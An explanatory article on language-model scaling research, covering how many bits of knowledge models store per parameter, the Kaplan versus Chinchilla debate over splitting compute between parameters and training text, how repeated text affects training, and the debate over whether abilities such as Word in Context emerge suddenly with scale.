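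After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes, so a person's facts took up roughly 24 parameters. Reducing each parameter to one byte after training lost no knowledge, but reducing it to half a byte cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

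Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models of several sizes on random sequences. Random data contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

The figures of 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter come from experiments that measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 3.6 as a refinement of the earlier 2. Morris and colleagues count everything a model retains about exact sequences, usable or not. Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that the model has learned from sentences with varied wording, linked to a name, and can supply in answer to a question. A model may need extra capacity to store information in this more usable form. Neither figure is a universal constant. *How Large Must a Model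 Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' approach to random labels and another family of small transformers, and measured only 0.78 bits per parameter.

Real models probably store much less than the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, because reaching that capacity required each fact to appear 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was irrelevant to the test, models given 100 exposures stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the irrelevant text, or half as much if the useful text was labelled.

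This may help explain PaLM's results on factual questions. At 2 bits per parameter, even the 8-billion-parameter model could hold 16 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for Wikipedia and the textbooks. Yet it answered only about a tenth of Natural Questions correctly, and lack of space alone is unlikely to explain that score. Larger models also seem to learn more from each exposure. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models memorised their training data faster than smaller ones, so they might retain facts that appear only a few times.

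## How should a fixed budget be split between parameters and text?

Adding parameters lowers the loss, but with a fixed amount of compute C, doubling the parameter count N halves the number of training tokens D that the budget covers. The loss is higher than necessary if the model is too small to make full use of the text, or too large to train on enough text within the budget. Researchers call the split with the lowest loss compute-optimal.

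Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most extra compute should go into parameters. They advised a developer with ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as many tokens. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. A thousandfold increase in compute would multiply parameters by about 166 and tokens by about 6 under the 2020 advice, while equal growth would multiply both by about 32.

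### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways.

They first trained each model size, up to 10 billion parameters, four times with learning-rate schedules of different lengths. The learning rate sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is, and a schedule lowers it gradually until training ends. They then plotted the loss of every run against the compute it had used so far. The lower edge of these curves, called the envelope, shows the lowest loss any run reached at each amount of compute. They took the model size and token count at 1,500 points along the envelope and found that the best model size N and the best token count D both grow as C^0.50, where C is compute.

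For their equal-compute curves, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Within each budget they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. The final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones were trained on too few tokens. Across the nine budgets, the best parameter count grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best token count as compute to the power 0.51. When they repeated this on other data, the parameter exponent was 0.50 for another collection of web text and 0.53 for computer code.

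Finally, they fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss the formula allows. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The five constants (E, A, B, α and β) come from the fit.

The best split follows from this formula. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the text by 1%, which leaves the compute unchanged. The parameter term then shrinks by about α% and the data term grows by about β%. If the saving is bigger than the cost, the model was too small, and if it is smaller, the model was too large. At the best split the two changes cancel:

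α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so the number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. If β is larger than α, the data term falls faster with scale, so parameters should grow faster than tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

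The three methods share many of the same runs, so they aren't independent experiments, but they rest on different assumptions. The equal-compute curves show, without any formula for the loss, that each budget has a best model size. A formula is needed only to predict the best size for larger budgets.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested the three methods at the compute budget of Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model. That budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine. Extrapolated to it, the three methods gave a best model size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This was 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher.

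Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost everything. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. It averaged 65.1% over 62 BIG-bench tasks, compared with 54.4% for Gopher, and did worse on only four. With 64 solved examples in the prompt, it answered 35.5% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 28.2% for Gopher. The gains were smaller on common-sense tests. Chinchilla scored 1.6 points higher than Gopher on HellaSwag, and both scored 81.8% on PIQA.

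Some of this improvement may come from changes other than the split. DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), stored a more precise copy of the parameters during training, altered the vocabulary slightly and mixed its sources of text in different proportions. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimiser and the more precise copy clearly lowered the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training text was more likely to include passages from the language-modelling tests. They therefore put more weight on question-answering tests.

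DeepMind also compared the two rules in a smaller, cleaner experiment. At 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives a best size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the envelope method gives 2.86 billion. DeepMind trained models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss. This supports the new rule at that budget. Chinchilla's much larger lead over Gopher shows that the rule's shift toward smaller models was at least in the right direction at a budget a few hundred times larger. With only two large runs, that comparison couldn't show whether 70 billion parameters was the best size or merely better than 280 billion.

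### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement mainly on learning-rate schedules. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length, about 130 billion tokens, for all their models, and estimated the results of shorter training from losses partway through these runs. Those losses are higher than a schedule matched to the shorter training would give, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. In Hoffmann and colleagues' trials, a schedule more than 25% longer than the actual training clearly raised the final loss.

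Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed to model size. Many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of theirs had more than 500 million. The best model size doesn't follow a perfectly straight line on a logarithmic graph, so a line fitted to very small models can have a different slope from one fitted to larger models. The curve bends towards smaller models at high compute, so even their rule might overestimate the best size for very large budgets.

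Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler explanation, which is that the two teams counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding tables, while DeepMind included them. The smallest model in Kaplan's 2020 study had 768 parameters outside these tables, which would fit a single layer of width 8. At that width, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the token embedding table alone would add about 402,000 parameters.

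This affects the exponent because the tables take up a smaller share of larger models. When the total parameter count doubles, the count without the tables more than doubles. Leaving the tables out therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does. To measure the effect, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in the 2020 size range, then analysed them without the tables. They got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used, compared with the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported.

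Pearce and Song then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with the tables included and 0.74 without them. Changing the schedules made much less difference. When they replaced the single schedule of the 2020 study with several schedules per model, as DeepMind had done, the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation implies that it should have fallen.

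Experiments on models this small can't rule out a larger effect of schedules at greater scale. Pearce and Song cite larger experiments by Porian and colleagues, who reproduced the 2020 study and also ranked the omission of the embedding tables as the most important cause. The second was a warm-up period (the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises from zero) that was too long for the small models, and the third was incomplete tuning of other settings. Both analyses support Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent but disagree with their explanation of why the earlier one was wrong.

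### Epoch's refit and later checks

With the published constants, the formula for the loss gives a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but the other two methods and Chinchilla itself point to about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation, investigated this discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). DeepMind hadn't released its losses, so they reconstructed them from a figure in DeepMind's paper, where each dot's position shows a model's size and compute and its colour shows the loss. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses and very little text per parameter, which left 240 points.

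Refitting the formula to these points gave different constants:

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E (floor, in nats) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.454 | 0.513 |

With the new constants, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. For Chinchilla's compute budget, these constants give an optimum of about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind trained.

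This happened because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. A fitting program adjusts the constants step by step and stops when further adjustments barely reduce the error. The averages were so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set.

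Stopping early also made the results look far too certain. Researchers estimate uncertainty by refitting a formula to many random resamples of the data and measuring how much the answers vary. Here the answers hardly varied because the program barely moved from its starting point each time. The published 80% interval for the parameter exponent ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues obtained an interval about 50 times wider, and calculated that one as narrow as the original would have required roughly 600,000 training runs. The wider interval matters more as budgets grow, and for models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

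The refit read losses from colours, which is imprecise. Sun and Xiao (2026) checked it in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, using a program that reads the drawing instructions stored in a figure's file. They recovered 115 runs from another Chinchilla figure, which shows the loss on an axis. Their exponent was again about 0.50, with an interval more than 40 times as wide as the published one, so imprecise colour reading can't explain the correction.

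*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) checks the parameter counts instead. Hoffmann and colleagues list the dimensions of 50 models, and the parameter counts calculated from those dimensions with a standard formula all differ from the reported counts, by up to 15.2%. The best ratio stays at about 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts are used in the fit. Schaeffer and colleagues then introduced deliberate errors. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the ratio but leaves it constant across budgets. Adding the same number to every count makes the best ratio change as compute grows, because the addition is large relative to a small model's count but negligible relative to a big one's. Leaving out embedding tables distorts the counts in a similar way.

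These checks all reanalyse DeepMind's runs. They make it very likely that the runs support about 20 tokens per parameter, but they can't show that other text or training methods would give the same number. Besiroglu and colleagues cite two outside results. The team behind PaLM 2, Google's successor to PaLM, also found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The Chinese company DeepSeek found roughly proportional growth too, but with fewer tokens per parameter for higher-quality text.

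### What else could PaLM's compute have bought?

The 540-billion-parameter PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, or only 1.4 per parameter. Applying Epoch's refit to all three PaLM models shows how much the shortages of parameters and text each add to the loss. The last row gives the best split of the largest model's compute between parameters and text.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Parameter term (nats) | Data term (nats) | Loss above the floor (nats) |
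|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 98 | 0.173 | 0.093 | 0.266 |
| PaLM 62B | 13 | 0.085 | 0.093 | 0.178 |
| PaLM 540B | 1.4 | 0.040 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| Best split: 154B, 2.7 trillion tokens | 18 | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.121 |

The data term is the same for all three PaLM models because they were trained on the same amount of text. The shortage of parameters adds almost twice as much loss as the shortage of text in the smallest model, but less than half as much in the largest. Even a model with infinitely many parameters, trained on the same 780 billion tokens, would have had a loss only 0.040 nats lower than PaLM 540B's.

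The table also helps explain the diminishing returns in PaLM's benchmark scores. The estimated loss falls by 0.088 nats from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by 0.045 from 62 to 540 billion, about half as much. PaLM's gains on MMLU shrank by a similar proportion, although test scores don't generally follow the loss so closely.

By this estimate, Google could have used the same compute to train a model with roughly 150 billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens and reached a lower loss. It could also have matched PaLM's loss with about 117 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens, using 58% of the compute.

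The corresponding difference in loss is only 0.012 nats. Loss changes slowly with model size near the optimum, so a model several times too large can still come close to the lowest loss. For comparison, the refit gives a difference of 0.026 nats between Gopher and Chinchilla, whose MMLU scores are 7.5 points apart, though DeepMind's other changes may have contributed to that gap. A smaller PaLM would also have cost much less each time it was used.

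Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of algorithmic progress estimates the gain from Chinchilla's approach at PaLM's scale at about four times, more than double the estimate from Epoch's refit. The estimate depends heavily on the constants and the starting point. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, the same calculation gives PaLM a waste factor of 2.9 and an optimal size of only 79 billion parameters. The starting point matters even more, because Google had already moved away from the common practice of training on 300 billion tokens. If it had kept to that amount, PaLM's compute would have been enough to train a model with 1.4 trillion parameters, and the waste factor by Epoch's refit would have been about five. Comparing two general rules can therefore give a larger gain than comparing Chinchilla's rule with the model Google actually trained.

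Both estimates extrapolate a long way. PaLM's compute was more than 800 times the largest of DeepMind's nine equal-compute budgets, and its training text and vocabulary were different. An independent set of runs shows how much this can matter. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to 60 new runs on filtered web text. The fit gave α = 0.30 and β = 0.43, which imply an exponent of 0.59 for parameters, between the Chinchilla and Kaplan values. Extrapolated to PaLM's compute, it gives an optimal size of about 630 billion parameters, which would make PaLM, at 540 billion, slightly too small.

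That last figure is not very reliable, because the largest model in the fit had about a billion parameters and the longest run used 6 billion tokens. The Chinchilla fit comes from much larger models, and it is supported by a test at nearly a quarter of PaLM's compute, in which Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. Still, the contrast between the fits shows that a modest change in two exponents can reverse the conclusion about PaLM when the formula is extrapolated so far beyond the data. There is fairly good evidence that PaLM had too little text for its size, but much weaker evidence for any particular number, such as 1.7 or 4.

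### When the text runs out

The alternative PaLM would have needed 3.5 times as much text as Google used. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula assumes that a developer can always get more text, and that every token is new to the model. By the envelope method, a compute-optimal model with 520 billion parameters needs 11 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion. A developer who runs out of good text can train on the same text several times, but the model learns less from each further pass.

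Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2023. As Lovelace and colleagues explain it, the formula replaces the token count D with an effective amount of text:

effective text = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant that controls how quickly repeated text loses its value. Lovelace and colleagues estimated R* at about 7.75 from their own runs. With that value, four passes over the text would be worth about as much as one pass over 3.5 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes would be worth about as much as one pass over 7.6 times as much. No number of passes would be worth more than 8.75 times the original amount.

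In this formula, repeating text helps less and less but never does harm. In practice, a model trained too many times on a small body of text begins to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula also lowers the effective number of parameters for models that are large relative to their training text, but Lovelace and colleagues found that it still predicted too low a loss after many passes.

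They therefore added a penalty. In its simplest form, the formula treats every repeated token as new and then adds

P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token, because a large model memorises a small text more easily. A more flexible version has separate exponents for the passes, the parameters and the text. Lovelace and colleagues tested both on models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. The simple penalty explained 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula.

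According to the flexible version, going from 1 pass to 8 with a model of 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens lowers the data term by 0.83 nats and adds a penalty of 0.135, so the repetition helps considerably. Going from 8 passes to 16 lowers the data term by another 0.15 nats but raises the penalty by about 0.35, so it would have been better to stop training earlier.

Once repetition becomes harmful, extra compute is best used to train a larger model for fewer passes over the text. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The original Chinchilla formula, which counts repeated text as new, led to a model with 700 million parameters, ten passes and a loss of 3.02 nats. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula led to 950 million parameters, seven passes and a loss of 2.96. Lovelace and colleagues' new formula led to 2.2 billion parameters,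 three passes and a loss of 2.88.

Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, favouring smaller models and more passes over the text. Lovelace and colleagues traced the difference to the constants for unrepeated text, which Muennighoff's team had taken from DeepMind's data instead of fitting them to its own. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the team's single-pass runs, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. With the fitted constants, Muennighoff and colleagues' formula also favoured larger models.

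If Google had no more suitable text, a model with 154 billion parameters would have had to train on the same 780 billion tokens three and a half times to use the same compute. Under the simple penalty, this repetition would have added about 0.011 nats to the loss, almost cancelling the 0.012 nats gained from the better split. The flexible version gives a much larger penalty. These figures are rough because they apply a result from models of up to a billion parameters to one 150 times as large, but they suggest that PaLM's size was clearly wasteful only if Google could have found more text.

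The penalty for repetition also depends on weight decay, a common training setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which makes memorising harder. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it to ten times its usual strength, the constant P fell by about 70%. The stronger setting increased the loss when the model read the text only once, but with 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP it lowered the loss by 0.13 nats. It also changed the best split from 3 billion parameters and two passes to 1 billion parameters and six passes.

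Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) go further by adjusting the weight decay for every model. Their paper, *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, summarizes a longer one led by Baron. They trained transformers on fixed sets of text, varying the size of the set, the size of the model and the number of passes. The best weight decay rose steeply with both model size and the number of passes. When they adjusted it to match, the best parameter count and the best number of passes both kept growing with compute, even though the text stayed the same. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a fixed amount of text allows only one model size.

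They also averaged the predictions of several models, a technique called ensembling. Some of these models were copies saved at different points in a single training run, which required no extra training compute, and others came from separate runs. With both techniques, the loss on a fixed set of text kept falling as compute increased, while with earlier methods it eventually rose.

The experiments behind these findings were small. One set of results comes from models of three sizes trained on 50 million tokens. The researchers checked their rule for weight decay and learning rate at 16 times the compute used to fit it, and it gave a loss within 0.01 nats of the best they could find.

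The quadrillion parameters in the title come from a much longer extrapolation, to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP. This is 100,000 times as much text as in the 50-million-token experiments and about 40,000 times PaLM's training compute. At that scale, the paper's formula gives more than 300 parameters per token, or over 1.5 quadrillion in total, while the Chinchilla rule gives 250 billion parameters for the same amount of text. The larger total counts the parameters of every model in the ensemble, so no single network would be that large, but a user would have to run all of them to get the averaged prediction.

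## Do new abilities appear suddenly at a certain size?

Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, but some of PaLM's scores on individual tasks rose suddenly. Later in 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected dozens of cases in which smaller models scored no better than chance and a larger one did well. Researchers have argued about these cases ever since, partly because people use "emergent" for three different claims: that an ability appears suddenly, that nobody could have predicted it from smaller models, and that models below some size lack it. One of these claims can be true of an ability when the others are false.

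### The catalogue

The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of score against scale, such an ability stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above it, so extrapolating from small models would not have predicted the rise. The general idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. A selection from the paper's list shows how widely the thresholds vary:

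| Ability | Model | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
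| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

As with PaLM, the gaps between model sizes are wide, so these figures are only upper limits on where each rise began. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the Gopher models in the paper go straight from 7.1 to 280 billion. The thresholds also differ between model families. On a BIG-bench arithmetic test, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA did so only at 68 billion.

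Two of the researchers sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They listed 58 tasks on which scores rose smoothly, 25 that emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, 42 that emerged with PaLM, and 45 on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups. The 42 that emerged with PaLM include guessing a film from emoji, naming geometric shapes, spotting logical fallacies, debugging code and answering questions in Persian. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM managed 14 of them, so at most 28 needed the largest model.

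The researchers found no clear pattern in which tasks were emergent. The share of emergent tasks was high for analogies and word meanings but fairly low for arithmetic, even though some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic. Classifying tasks also depends on judgement. The paper lists a periodic table task as improving smoothly, but the BIG-bench team had named it as one with an unpredictable jump, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

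### The case of Word in Context

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in another about a loan. Guessing gets half the answers right. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. With several examples it reached about 55% on the practice questions, but this small gain didn't seem to come from scale and disappeared on the official test.

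GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design explained its chance-level score. GPT-3 reads text from left to right, so its representation of a word can draw only on what came before, and it learns by predicting the next token. A bidirectional network can use the words on both sides and can learn by repairing damaged text, which seems better suited to comparing two uses of a word. Brown and colleagues therefore suggested training a bidirectional model of about GPT-3's size. Chinchilla, another left-to-right model, also scored at chance, even though DeepMind trained it on more than four times as much text as GPT-3.

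PaLM also works from left to right. Its 62-billion-parameter version, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3, didn't beat chance. The 540-billion-parameter version did, by a clear margin, without any of the changes that Brown and colleagues had proposed.

Their diagnosis may still be right. A bidirectional model might have learned the task at a fraction of PaLM's size, which would make the left-to-right design a handicap that scale can overcome. But the case does show that a model's failure at one size, even with a plausible explanation, is weak evidence that larger models of the same kind will fail.

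### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the reported jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls smoothly as the parameter count grows. The probability of getting a token right is then

p = e^(−loss)

which also rises smoothly. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of the answer are right, and the tokens are independent of one another, the score is about p^L. If the test instead counts wrong tokens, the average count is L × (1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens:

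| Loss per token (nats) | Probability that a token is right | Whole answers right | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Between the top two rows, the model produces three fewer wrong tokens per answer, and its accuracy on whole answers rises by 11 points. Between the bottom two, it produces only one and a half fewer, but accuracy rises by 49 points. The model improves steadily, but a graph of whole-answer accuracy shows little change and then a steep climb.

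Small tests make this worse. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it appears to lack an ability that it has in a weak form. Multiple-choice tests can also hide gradual improvement, because a model gets a point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising that probability from 0.30 to 0.49 adds nothing to the score, while raising it to 0.51 gives full credit.

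The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. In a long sum, for example, one carrying mistake can make several digits wrong. They use the formula to show the general shape of the curve, so it doesn't need to be exact.

### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and image networks

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to outside users, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When an answer counted only if it was entirely correct, accuracy on longer answers jumped at the largest size. When the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly. With many more test questions, the researchers found that even the smallest model got whole answers right more often than chance. Accuracy fell with answer length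 roughly as p^L predicts.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* found that at most five of BIG-bench's 39 scoring methods produced jumps. Two of these, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results use those two methods, since very common methods would account for most emergent abilities in any case. The paper also ran a more direct test on LaMDA, whose outputs were available. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

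The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported them. Small networks that compress and rebuild pictures improve gradually with size, but they seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when the researchers counted only pictures rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off. Networks that classify handwritten characters also seemed to improve abruptly when an answer counted only if several characters in a row were labelled correctly. These experiments show that scoring alone can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

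The paper states that language models may well have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones look like mirages. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. His team could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, because outsiders had no access to them. The harsher scoring is sometimes the relevant one. Someone who needs the product of two numbers has little use for an answer with nine of its ten digits right, so the steep curve correctly describes how useful the model is to that person.

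### Replies from multiple-choice tasks

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had anticipated part of the objection. Its researchers examined six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA models of up to 27 billion parameters scored near chance, and found that the loss on the right answers was already falling at those sizes on all six. They accepted that accuracy had hidden real progress, but argued that scoring didn't explain everything, because three tasks that required written answers still showed jumps under scores that give partial credit for overlapping words. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such scores can also change abruptly. BLEU, a common one, depends on matching four-word sequences, so it can give zero to a perfect three-word answer.

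The sudden improvement is harder to explain away on the three multiple-choice tasks among the six. The loss on both the right and wrong options fell as LaMDA grew, because larger models assigned extremely low probabilities less often. The two losses separated only at a certain size, and accuracy then rose. On these tasks, the smooth early improvement in loss shows that the model's predictions were becoming less extreme, not that it was learning to tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is thin, since one of the three tasks has only 32 questions.

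Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that the Brier score can also improve without a model learning anything about the subject. On a question with four options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75. A model that is confidently wrong scores worse, so it can improve towards 0.75 simply by becoming less confident. On MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, the Brier score improved early in training but got no better than 0.75 until accuracy also began to rise. The probability of the correct option showed the same turning point. Du and colleagues didn't examine the LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer's team had used, so the smooth Brier curves on those tasks may or may not have the same cause.

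### Thresholds in loss instead of size

Du and colleagues also asked whether size was the right quantity to plot scores against. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted scores against pre-training loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large model trained briefly if their losses were equal.

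On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2 nats and then climbed. These four were MMLU, C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues suggest redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss but present in models with lower loss.

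This definition explains why the number of parameters at which an ability appears can change with the amount of training data. Suppose an ability appears when the loss falls to 2.0 nats on Chinchilla's training text. By Epoch's refit of the Chinchilla formula, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 270 billion parameters to reach that loss, while one trained on 3 trillion tokens would need only about 20 billion. Developers who kept to 300 billion tokens, once a common amount, would have concluded that the ability required hundreds of billions of parameters.

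The threshold of 2.2 nats applies only to these experiments, because a different vocabulary or different text changes the loss. Du and colleagues also kept the network design nearly constant, and they cite work in which models with a low loss performed poorly at few-shot tasks after a change of training text. It is also unclear what the models learned at the threshold. Other researchers have traced jumps on MMLU to models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a much narrower skill than knowing the subjects it tests. Learning the format can't fully explain the results here, because RACE is also multiple choice and scores on it rose from the start, while the mathematics problems have no answer options. Du and colleagues think the tasks behave differently because some are harder than others.

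### Many training runs at one size

Almost all of this evidence comes from one training run at each size. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting parameter values and the random order of its training text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not, with few in between.

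As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped. For example, suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score zero, and the share of successes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. The average score rises evenly, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%, but the most common score is zero at the two smaller sizes and 90% at the two larger ones. A developer who trains one model of each size could easily see a sudden jump, even though hundreds of runs would show the odds of success improving gradually.

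The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss, so harsh scoring didn't cause it. This counts against the strongest reading of the mirage argument, since a given model had either learned the method or not. It also counts against the idea that an ability requires the size at which a jump shows up. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, with far fewer layers than it took for most runs to succeed.

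Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used a shortcut. They took two finished Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output step with random values, and trained each model further from 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text, the smaller model's runs split into a group that scored near zero, failing to answer in the right format, and a group that scored at or above chance. All of the larger model's runs reached roughly chance or better. The study tested how partly reset models relearn a format, which is very different from training PaLM several times from scratch. But it raises the possibility that a second PaLM 540B, trained from another seed, would not have improved sharply on some of the tasks where the first one did.

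Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models as they learned a skill. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and copies saved throughout training. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the input. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In each successful run, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

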